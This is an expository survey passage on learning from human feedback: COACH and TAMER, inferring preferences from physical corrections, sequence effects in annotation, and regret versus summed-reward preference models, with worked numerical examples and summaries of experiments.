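COACH provably converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for every state s and action a equals Q(s, a) − v(s). Here v(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. Both the advantage and Q itself satisfy this condition. Adding the same amount to the rating of every action in a state doesn't change the average policy update, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

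A generally cheerful or grumpy trainer can still satisfy this condition, but the trainer has to judge each action by what this particular dog will do next. Suppose the virtual dog usually walks straight from the start cell through the green cells, for a return of 0. One day it takes the first step of the clean route, but its current policy will bring it straight back to the start and then through the green cells. Each of the two wasted steps has a reward of −1, so the first step has a return and an advantage of −2. The proof requires the trainer to scold the dog for that step, but most trainers would probably praise it, because the step is right if the dog then continues along the clean route.

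MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages, and in practice has to estimate the learner's policy by watching it. People seem to be reasonably good at part of this. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, trainers rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its true ability in the 2019 analysis. The average correlation for day-to-day improvement was only 0.44. It is also easier to know that a dog makes the right move about 90% of the time than to know which mistake it is likely to make in each cell.

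COACH allows the feedback for an action to change as the learner's policy changes, but the task has to stay the same because the Q-values come from a fixed reward that the trainer has in mind. The proof no longer applies if the trainer gets tired and starts scolding some actions more than others, or changes their mind about whether walking on green matters.

### Training a robot with COACH and TAMER

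MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The training used a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

Three of the five behaviours were fairly simple: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far but backing off when near. The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it separately to approach each object and turn away when close, then put both objects in the room. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave +4 when the robot arrived. Animal trainers call this lure training. Afterwards, the robot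 went to the cylinder without the ball.

The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simple ones and tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them.

The researchers reproduced this forgetting in a simple test. They first used TAMER to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession that added up to a large signal. Then they taught it to move forwards when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. It responded by moving forwards.

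TAMER treated the reward as a new measurement of how good it was to stay still. Suppose its estimates with both objects in view were 5 for staying and 3 for moving, and staying then received a rating of 1. If the program moves its estimate 60% of the way towards the new rating, the estimate for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the estimate for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying, including this 1, makes the robot more likely to stay.

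Forgetting of this kind would be a problem for any trainer who praises a behaviour less once the learner knows it. But the comparison was set up in a way that suits COACH, because the trainer deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. The researchers report no success rates over repeated trials, and nobody outside the team trained the robot. TAMER had also worked well on Nexi with an expert trainer.

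The lure training depended on the advantage and also on a fading record of recent actions, which the robot's version of COACH keeps so that one signal can affect many of them. For +1 and −1, the record fades by 5% with every decision, so an action from one second earlier gets about a fifth of the credit. For +4, it fades by 0.01%, so an action from ten seconds earlier still gets about 97%. The +4 at the cylinder could therefore reinforce the whole approach. TAMER spread each signal over a window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, which was too short to cover the approach. A longer window might have helped TAMER with the lure, although not with the forgetting.

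### Do people's ratings behave like advantages?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* lists TAMER and COACH among the early work behind today's methods for learning from human preferences. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation (2025)* still describes the advantage as a more accurate reflection of how human feedback changes during learning. The advantage is more accurate than a fixed label in one important respect, because it predicts that people will rate the same step higher when it is an improvement. But people's ratings differ from advantages in at least two ways.

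The unchanged "alright" dogs received an average rating of −18.3, even though their usual step had an advantage of 0. This result might be harmless if these trainers were simply stern and would have rated every action in the cell lower by the same amount, which the proof allows. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because everyone rated the same first step and nobody rated the alternatives.

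If the trainers disliked the detour in particular, their scolding would push COACH away from it. That helps if the dog then finds the short clean route. But because a scolding doesn't identify the right action, COACH makes every other action in the cell more likely, including walking straight onto the green cells. The trainers may have to scold the dog again before it finds the right one.

The other difference appears when a dog has nothing left to learn. If the ratings in the 2019 experiment were advantages, trainers should have been rating correct steps 0 after seven perfect days. They were still giving about +0.43, on a scale where "good dog" is +0.5. Their praise had been falling by about 0.05 a day, so at that rate it would have taken about nine more days to disappear. The trainers may have suspected that the dog could still make mistakes, but their ratings look more like labels that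 slowly fade than like advantages. Continued praise does little harm to COACH, since it only strengthens a habit that the dog should keep.

### When the program assumes the wrong kind of feedback

If people mix labels with comparisons, a designer needs to know how badly each method fails when its assumption is wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 8 × 5 cells. The learner had to get from one corner to another along the bottom edge, without stepping on the six cells between them. They combined three kinds of simulated feedback with three learning algorithms and ran each combination 99 times:

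| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on a bad cell | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Labels: also +1 for each correct action | Did poorly | Did best | Did nearly as well as TAMER |
| Advantages | Struggled for most of training | Did very badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Q-learning failed with labels because of a reward cycle much like the one in the garden. The learner can take a correct step for +1, step back for 0 and repeat this forever. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, this cycle is worth about 50, while reaching the goal is worth at most 6.

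COACH did poorly with task rewards because this version applied each signal only to the latest action, so the +5 at the goal couldn't reinforce the steps that led there. With a fading record of earlier actions, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. TAMER failed with advantages because it treated shrinking feedback as a drop in the action's value.

COACH is therefore the safest of the three when a trainer comments on each action and the designer doesn't know whether the comments are labels or comparisons. It handled both, whereas TAMER handled only labels and Q-learning handled neither. But the simulated trainer calculated each advantage from the learner's exact policy. A person who overestimates the dog's current skill might scold a step that is an improvement, and COACH would then make that step less likely.

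## Is each correction or rating independent of the one before?

When people correct a robot by hand, they often make the second push because of what the first one did. Most learning methods treat the two pushes as independent evidence. Ratings have the same problem, though it is less obvious, since someone who has just scored a terrible piece of work may score the next one more generously.

### How a robot learns from a push

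*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table. If the arm holds the mug too high, a person sitting nearby pushes the arm down. A traditional controller gives way to the push and then returns to its original path. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants.

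To work out which path the person intended, the robot first bends its planned path at the point of the push, moving the neighbouring points part of the way and keeping both ends fixed. It gives any path ξ a score, R(ξ; θ), which is the sum of features such as the mug's height and tilt, each multiplied by a weight. The robot has to learn these weights, θ.

The person wants a path with a high score but would rather not push hard. The probability that they turn the robot's path ξ_R into a new path ξ_H is therefore proportional to

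exp[ R(ξ_H; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² ],

where the second term stands for effort and λ sets how much the person minds it. This is a noisy choice, because better paths are more likely but the person may still pick a worse one. For several pushes, the robot multiplies the probabilities, as in the factorised likelihood described earlier.

After some approximations, the calculation becomes a simple update. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path and η is a small constant, then

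new θ = old θ + η × [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].

If the person's path keeps the mug closer to the table, the robot puts more weight on closeness. Each push adds its own adjustment, and a later push can't change how the robot interpreted an earlier one.

### Two arms and one bag

Li and colleagues give an example where assuming that corrections are independent goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet area on the right of a table. The person wants the bag in a green area on the left, without squeezing or stretching it, but can move only one arm at a time. Pushing the right arm to the left squeezes the bag, and then pushing the left arm the same way restores its shape.

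This example of what the robot learns uses invented numbers. Suppose the robot is considering two goals, both of which put the bag in the green area. Under the "careful" goal the bag must keep its shape, and under the "careless" goal its shape doesn't matter. Moving either arm one step to the left adds 3 points. Pushing the near arm subtracts 1 point for effort, and pushing the far arm subtracts 2 because the person has to reach for it. Under the careful goal, each step of mismatch between the arms also subtracts 5. At each turn the person can push the near arm, push the far arm or do nothing.

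Under the careful goal, pushing the near arm scores 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, pushing the far arm scores −4, and doing nothing scores 0. The probability of pushing the near arm is e⁻³ / (e⁰ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.05. Under the careless goal the same push scores 3 − 1 = 2, and its probability is about 0.67. The person then pushes the far arm, which brings the bag back into shape:

| | Careful goal | Careless goal |
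|---|---|---|
| Probability of pushing the near arm | 0.047 | 0.665 |
| Probability of then pushing the far arm | 0.997 | 0.245 |
| Product | 0.046 | 0.163 |
| Robot's belief, starting from even odds | 22% | 78% |

The robot picks the wrong goal, although the person did what a careful person should. The push on the near arm counted against the careful goal by about 14 to 1, and the later push on the far arm favoured it by only about 4 to 1.

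The model goes wrong because it evaluates the push on the near arm by the path that would result if nobody touched the robot again. But the person chose that push knowing that they would move the other arm next. Multiplying the probabilities would do no harm here if the model included this plan.

Losey and colleagues deal with a related problem, in which a person who means to lower the mug also tilts it by accident. Their alternative update changes only the weight of the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. This might also work for the grocery robot, if it treated the push on the near arm as a correction to the destination and ignored the squeeze. Li and colleagues didn't include this update in their comparison, so their results don't show how much of the problem it would solve.

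### Scoring the whole sequence

Li and colleagues' solution is to give a whole series of K pushes one score, which they call the accumulated evidence:

D = (sum over i of α^(K−i) × R(ξ_i; θ)) − γ × (sum over i of ‖a_i‖²).

Here ξ_i is the path after push i, and a_i is the force of that push. The first sum rewards good paths at every stage, because people don't want to crush the bag even on the way to a good result. The discount α makes older paths count less. With α = 0 only the final path would matter, and with α = 1 a brief squeeze would matter as much as the final state of the bag. The second sum is the total effort, weighted by γ, and it counts against any goal that would have made some of the pushes unnecessary.

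The probability of the series is exp(D) divided by the total of exp(D) over every series of pushes the person could have made. This total, the normalising constant, matters when comparing goals. With α = 0.5 and the efforts from the example, the two pushes score 0.5 × (3 − 5) + 6 − 3 = 2 under the careful goal and 0.5 × 3 + 6 − 3 = 4.5 under the careless one. The careless goal scores higher only because it never penalises anything that happens to the bag.

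The robot must therefore compare the pushes with the person's alternatives. Under the careful goal, no other pair of moves scores above 2. Under the careless goal, pushing the near arm twice would have scored 5.5, so the person would have had no reason to reach for the far arm. If the robot divides by the exponential of the best possible score alone, the likelihoods are exp(2 − 2) = 1 and exp(4.5 − 5.5) = 0.37. The careful goal then has a probability of 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Dividing by the sum over all nine possible pairs of moves also gives 73%.

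With real robot arms, nobody can list all the alternatives, because the person can push at many different moments, in any direction and with any force. Li and colleagues therefore use the best score instead of the total over all alternatives, but the best score is still hard to find. The timing of the pushes is discrete, while their force is continuous. The program draws random times, uses an optimiser to find the best forces for those times, and keeps the highest score it finds over many attempts.

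It can do all this before the person arrives, because the best score depends only on the robot's starting plan, the candidate goal, the number of pushes and the model's settings. The program stores the results in a library, so while the person is pushing, the robot only has to calculate D for the actual pushes and look up the rest. However, the robot can then recognise only the goals in the library, and a different starting plan requires new calculations.

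### Testing the sequence model on people

Li and colleagues compared their model with two others. The independent model multiplies the probabilities of separate pushes. Once the person has finished, the final-trajectory model compares the last path with the original one.

Fifteen people tried a simulated version in a web browser, using the arrow keys to steer robots away from the wrong destination. They completed five episodes with a single robot and five with a team of two that had to keep in formation. The sequence model was the most accurate in both tasks. The final-trajectory model did about as well with one robot, because people could correct the path almost completely and the final path reflected what they wanted, but it did much worse with two.

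Nine other people then corrected two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to choose among three possible sets of preferences:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82% | 22 points |
| Final trajectory | 53% | 13 points |
| Independent | 31% | 27 points |

These figures correspond to 37, 24 and 14 correct answers in 45 episodes. Guessing would get about 15 right, so the independent model had learned nothing useful about the overall goal. Extra corrections could make it worse. It sometimes gave the right answer a high probability at first, then a low one after more pushes.

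A gap of 51 points is large even for nine people, but several features of the study favoured the sequence model. The researchers chose which preferences participants would teach, explained them, and showed a robot carrying them out. They also told participants to get the best behaviour with as little physical effort as possible, which is very close to the trade-off in their formula. Somebody at home might push harder than necessary or give up halfway. The robot also had only three candidate preferences to choose between, and participants never taught one that its designers hadn't listed.

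The researchers also chose a task in which single corrections mislead. A person lowering a coffee mug can often show everything they want with one push, and then the sequence model helps little. The results show that the independence assumption can fail badly when people have to make one thing worse to make another better, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

A later user study in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Treating each person's corrections as connected reduced the error in the estimated preferences across all the algorithms tested (F(1,29) = 10.1). The most accurate algorithm, Double MH, uses simulated corrections to avoid calculating the normalising constant directly.

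The difficulty still affects which data researchers analyse. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who could intervene several times in each trial. The analysis uses only the first correction in each trial to keep the calculations manageable. This avoids having to assume that corrections within a trial are independent, but it also leaves out any correction that repaired an earlier one.

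Planned sequences don't explain every correction that looks wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers compared each human action with the robot's own by estimating the return each would lead to if every later action were ideal. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A correction that set up a good second one should do well on this measure, so many of the corrections where the human action wasn't better were probably mistakes. A robot that treats every odd correction as part of a plan would misinterpret these mistakes.

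### Does one rating affect the next?

The task itself links each correction to the others, but ratings don't need to be linked. For example, someone scoring unrelated translations can't infer the quality of the twelfth from the quality of the eleventh.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether people's labels are in fact separate, using existing data from online workers. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label and a reference answer:

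label now = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × reference answer + random error.

If workers judge each item only on its merits, β₁ is 0. It is positive if the previous label shifts the next one towards it, perhaps because the worker uses it as an anchor, and negative if the previous label shifts the next one away. A negative β₁ can come from contrast, where an excellent item makes the next one look worse, or from the gambler's fallacy, where someone who has just answered "true" feels that a "false" is due.

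| Task | β₁ |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (true or false) | −0.19 |
| Which of two events happened first? (two options) | −0.51 |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? (mostly 0 to 100) | −0.03 |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? (0 to 100) | +0.03 |

For the two-option tasks, these figures exclude workers who gave the same answer to every item, and they measure the effect on the log-odds of an answer. With a coefficient of −0.51, a worker who gives an answer 50% of the time after the opposite answer gives it only about 38% of the time after that same answer. In the headline task, the effect disappeared among workers who agreed reasonably well with experts. This may be because those workers were better, but every worker also gave six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next, which could have weakened any carry-over.

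The translation result of +0.03 comes from the most reliable workers. With that coefficient, a previous rating of +50 on the dog trainer's slider would raise the next by 1.5 points. For workers whose scores the researchers rejected as poor, the coefficient was 0.19, which would raise the next rating by nearly 10 points.

The figure for reliable workers is probably too low. The reference answer for each translation was the average score from at least 15 workers, who had all seen the translations in the same order. If a bad translation lowered everyone's next score, it also lowered the reference answer, and the regression couldn't detect that part of the effect. A simpler comparison gives a larger effect, with translations that followed a low-scoring one getting scores 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a high-scoring one. That is 3.6 points for a worker whose scores have a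 standard deviation of 20 points, and Mathur and colleagues think it could change the ranking of translation systems.

Practice seems to reduce this dependence. Among reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of each batch of 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still learning to use the scale at first. But over a longer period, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that runs of identical labels got longer. Three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches, and their average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. The researchers interpret this as people starting to label automatically, although the trend was weak for one of the three.

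The direction of the effect also varies among rating tasks. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, while re-scoring texts, noticed that several very subjective texts in a row made them score the next one lower. This contrast effect is the opposite of the pull that Mathur and colleagues found for translations. A designer therefore can't apply a correction for this effect from one task to another.

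Even within a single item, answering one question can affect the answer to the next. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, but 39.3% when it came second.

### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

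Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two replies, which protects against some carry-over from one judgement to the next. Suppose a terrible pair of replies makes a labeller 3 points more generous to both replies in the next pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two scores, so the probability of each choice stays the same.

Comparing replies in pairs doesn't protect against carry-over from earlier ratings if it affects one reply more than the other. A labeller who has just read a rude reply might become more sensitive to tone and less interested in accuracy. Someone who has chosen the left-hand reply four times might feel it's time to choose the right-hand one. If the program places the replies on the left or right at random, that habit will add errors without consistently favouring either model.

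The order in which people encounter replies can also affect how they compare them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people judging spoken replies, which they have to hear one after the other, give extra weight to the last one they heard (a recency effect). The paper recommends varying the order and collecting ratings on a continuous scale, because a choice between two replies doesn't leave enough information to correct for the effect afterwards.

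### What random order can fix

In the translation data, the items were in random order, but every worker in a batch saw the same order, so averaging ratings from more workers helped only a little. The rating gap between translations that followed good ones and those that followed bad ones was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker and still 0.12 with 15.

Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order. Suppose the previous item shifts a rating by 3 points, up or down with equal probability. If 15 people share an order, their average is also off by 3. If each has a different order, the shifts partly cancel and the average is typically off by 3/√15, or about 0.8. Each individual rating is still off by 3 points, so random order doesn't help when only one person rates an item.

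When annotators rate the same items in different orders, carry-over from one item to the next can also make their scores disagree. The annotators of the Estonian texts each saw them in a different order, and the researchers suspect that this explains some of the differences between their scores. A program that treats such differences as personal taste will learn false preferences for each annotator.

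Random order protects comparisons between groups of items better than it protects the overall rate. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled phrases from research papers as annoying or not, and one of them used the label more often in a second batch on a different day. Because the items came in random order, a shift like this should affect every group of papers about equally, but it would still change the overall rate.

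Averaging works only if upward and downward shifts balance, and they may not. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) found an imbalance in language models that judge many items in one conversation, a job developers sometimes give them in place of people. Across 11 models, a history of mostly negative verdicts had about 1.6 times as much influence as a history of mostly positive ones, and even an equal mixture moved the answers towards "no". Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The simplest remedy for a language model is to start a new conversation for every item, which is impossible with a human labeller. If people have the same imbalance, randomizing the order of items will still leave their average ratings too low.

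Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about labellers' moods. If a labeller prefers reply A 70% of the time when calm and 40% of the time when upset, and is upset for a quarter of the labels, A wins 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5% of the time. More labels under the same conditions only make the estimate of 62.5% more precise. They propose ways to test for this effect but don't measure it.

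Random order isn't always best for accuracy. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) found that online workers judged documents' relevance to a topic significantly better when the relevant documents came first. Perhaps seeing good examples early teaches people what to look for. If so, giving them a few practice items before a random sequence might combine this benefit with those of random order.

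It is hard to say how large these effects are in the data behind today's language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully public human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing records needed to check whether people are consistent. In one dataset that does contain repeats, a person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Something other than the exchange changed those scores, but we can't tell whether carry-over was responsible without knowing what the person had rated just before.

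### When the order can't change

Someone teaching a learner live can't shuffle the order of the situations they respond to, because each one follows from the last. The dog's next step begins where its last one ended, and a push on the far arm makes sense only after a push on the near one. Likewise, when people compare a language model's replies at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose, so each choice determines what the next comparison is about.

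A program can instead include the previous signal in its model of the trainer. For the dog, it could add a single coefficient like β₁, which needs much less data than a separate estimate for each of the slider's 101 positions. The program has no expert ratings as a reference, so it would have to estimate the quality of each step at the same time. Otherwise it could count two good steps in a row as carry-over. With 300 ratings, the coefficient's standard error would be around 0.05, small enough to detect an effect of 0.19, like that of the rejected translation workers, but not one of 0.03.

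## Is a judgment of a whole sequence the sum of its steps?

A trainer who compares two clips of the virtual dog sees several steps in each but gives only one answer. The standard method assumes that the trainer adds up the rewards of the steps in each clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher total. People may instead judge where the dog is heading, or let one memorable step outweigh the rest.

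### Two walks with the same sum

Suppose the dog stands six steps from the goal in a large grid. One clip shows it taking three steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking three steps away. All six steps land on ordinary cells worth −1, so the rewards in each clip sum to −3, and the standard model predicts that trainers are equally likely to choose either clip. Knox and colleagues, who discuss a similar pair of two-step walks, expect people to prefer the walk towards the goal.

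They also imagine two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car races towards a brick wall but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car scrapes the wall and escapes. The first has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

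regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards + V(last state)],

where V is the best return available from a state. For the two walks this gives:

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first cell | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of rewards | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the last cell | 8 | 2 |
| Regret | 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0 | 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6 |

Replacing summed reward with regret in the Bradley–Terry model raises the probability of choosing the walk towards the goal from 50% to more than 99%. The regret formula also counts the value of the first cell, so a segment doesn't look good merely because the dog started near the goal. The two models agree when outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

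Regret still adds up step by step. Each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the extra step needed to come back, so three such steps have a total regret of 6. In general, the regret of a step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is now the expected return if the dog takes action a and then behaves perfectly. This is the advantage with its sign reversed, measured against perfect behaviour instead of the dog's current habits. Regret depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change as the dog improves. A trainer who judges by regret therefore breaks the summed-reward rule but can still give Markovian, time-consistent feedback.

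When outcomes involve luck, this general formula measures the quality of the decision rather than its result. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, so it has positive regret even if the ticket wins, whereas a summed-reward model would count the winnings.

### What people chose

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the task. Each move onto ordinary road cost $1 and each onto brick cost $2, with small changes for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. They removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

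Among pairs of clips whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3). Summed reward can't explain this because it doesn't account for position.

The regret model also predicted the choices better, though neither model did very well. Predictions were scored with a loss that is lower when a model gives more probability to what people actually chose. Guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for a person's choice. Some of the remaining error arises because neither model allows for the answer "same". The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a best route, but the researchers designed the task so that participants often couldn't work one out.

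The difference between the models mattered most when data were scarce. The researchers divided the choices into training sets of various sizes and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected some of the pairs only to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

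These participants knew the exact value of every cell, but someone judging a household robot has no such values to work from. The study therefore shows how people combine rewards they have learned, and is only indirect evidence of how they judge behaviour in daily life.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge sequences by regret, a program that models their judgments as sums of reward will misinterpret them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) shows that such a program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function instead of the reward function.

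The program looks for a number for each step such that the sums explain people's choices. Regret is itself a sum over steps, so the negative regrets are such numbers. In the dog's grid, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step directly away gets −2. The program then treats these numbers as rewards and looks for the behaviour with the highest return. The best action in every cell earns 0 and every worse action earns less, so the dog gets the highest possible return, 0, by always taking the best action. The dog therefore learns the right behaviour even though the program's assumption about how the trainer chooses is wrong. Learning can even be faster than with the true reward, because the dog no longer needs to look ahead.

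With real data, the program can only estimate these numbers, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine their overall level. Adding 1.5 to every step raises the score of every three-step clip by 4.5, so no predicted choice changes. But a step towards the goal followed by a step back now earns 1.5 − 0.5 = +1, so the dog can keep earning reward by pacing back and forth forever. If the level is too low, the learner instead tries to end the task, which is harmful when it should continue.

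One remedy is to include clips that run past the end of the task, where every further step counts as 0. This ties the other numbers to a fixed level. It made a large difference in the researchers' simulations on small grids but didn't remove the bias completely. A program that judged by regret produced all the labels in these simulations. Knox and colleagues suggest that this harmless version of the mistake may explain why methods based on summed reward work so well in practice even though they describe people's judgments poorly.

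The same argument applies to chatbots. Developers usually collect comparisons of single replies and train the model as if each reply were a complete task, although real conversations last several turns. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if labellers judge by summed reward, but not if they judge by regret, because a reply's score then already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation and the model can choose the reply with the highest score.

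### Asking for a different judgment

People can also change how they judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to move human raters towards one model or the other in experiments with the delivery game.

Showing raters each clip's sum or regret next to it moved their preferences towards whichever measure they saw, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate one of the two had the same effect, with ten people in each group. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved raters slightly but significantly towards sums (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the shift wasn't significant, with nine people per group.

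In another experiment, people learned one of the two rules in the delivery game and then rated clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in sums carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers attribute the failure to fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. Training in regret also had less room to help, because untrained raters in the new game already followed regret more closely than the trained raters followed sums.

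A closer match between rater and model doesn't guarantee better learning. In the delivery game, people trained to use sums followed the summed-reward model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the open-level problem, which exists even if people add up rewards perfectly.

### Rewards with a memory

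Regret can't explain a judgment that depends on what the dog did on the way to its current cell, such as whether it picked up the key to a treasure.

The reward models of Early and colleagues carry a memory along the trajectory and learn from scores generated by a program. In Timer, where the treasure changes from harmful to valuable halfway through, a model without memory misjudged a trajectory's total score by about 11 points, while the best model with memory was off by less than 1. In the key task, the error was about 2.8 points without memory and 0.6 for the best model with it.

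The way a model uses its memory also matters. One version predicted only the total score from its final memory, and the researchers recovered each step's reward from the change in that prediction. It predicted totals well but estimated the rewards for single steps, which a learner needs, very poorly. The best version predicted each step's reward from the memory together with the current state and action, so the memory had to store only what had happened earlier. With fewer than 30% of the labels swapped, it still did better on nearly every measure than the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

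Early and colleagues point out that the memory could represent something in the world that the state leaves out, such as the key, or something in the rater's mind, such as a mood that earlier steps have changed. Their tasks test only the first possibility.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human labels. Their model scores a clip by

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

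and turns the difference between two scores into a probability in the usual way. Each reward r_t can depend on everything up to step t. Each weight w_t can depend on the whole clip, including later steps, so the model can give a decisive moment more influence than a dull one. If every weight is equal and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the standard model again, apart from its scale. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, learns both the rewards and the weights from people's choices.

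The people were the researchers themselves, who compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task. For each task, they trained simulated robots on rewards learned with the summed-reward model, with a memory model based on the work of Early and colleagues, and with their own. The average scores, where higher is better, were:

| Tasks | Summed reward | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Task's own reward |
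|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The Preference Transformer's advantage was large in the mazes and for the hopping robot. For the walking robot, the summed-reward model scored 72 and 108 on two datasets, while the Preference Transformer scored 71 and 110. On one of the arm's lifting tasks, the summed-reward model succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the Preference Transformer. Summing rewards was good enough in these cases, even with human labels.

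Another result from the same paper weakens the evidence from the mazes that people judge clips by their history. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a program that followed the summed-reward rule exactly, and the Preference Transformer did well on those too. They suggest that history helps it produce rewards that are easier to learn from. Some of its success with human labels may therefore have nothing to do with how people judge.

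The two simpler models did perform worse on several tasks when human labels replaced the program's, so the human labels reflected something those models missed. For example, the researchers considered whether the robot was facing the right way when they labelled, which the program did not. This could be a regret-like judgment about where the robot is heading, which needs no memory.

Double backflips are a better test because the task itself depends on history. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to turn over twice in each jump. The first and second turns can look the same in mid-air, so any careful judge would have to remember the first turn, and the reward has to depend on earlier steps too. The robot learned the double backflip with the Preference Transformer but not with a Markovian reward.

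### Peaks and endings

According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, rather than by the average. *PREFAB* (2026), which uses the rule to reduce the work of labelling emotions, reports that earlier research found this bias when people rated their own past feelings.

If trainers judged clips this way, the order of the steps would matter. Suppose three clips start in the same cell and stop in different cells from which the dog can still earn the same return. The peak-end score is the average of the worst step and the final one:

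| Clip | Step rewards | Sum | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cell first | −5, −1, −1, −1 | −8 | −3 |
| Green cell last | −1, −1, −1, −5 | −8 | −5 |
| Gravel throughout | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −8 | −2 |

The sums are equal. The regrets are also equal, because the first cells have the same value and so do the last cells. Neither model predicts a preference, but a trainer who follows the peak-end rule would choose the gravel and like the late green cell least.

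Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons often mention the rule, but most evidence that it affects judgments of robots and programs is indirect. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that people who watch a video may give too much weight to later and more intense moments. Its experiment therefore looped the videos and set no time limit, so that people could review every part. It didn't compare looped videos with videos shown once, so we don't know how large the bias is or whether looping reduces it. Three clips like those in the table would test for the bias directly.

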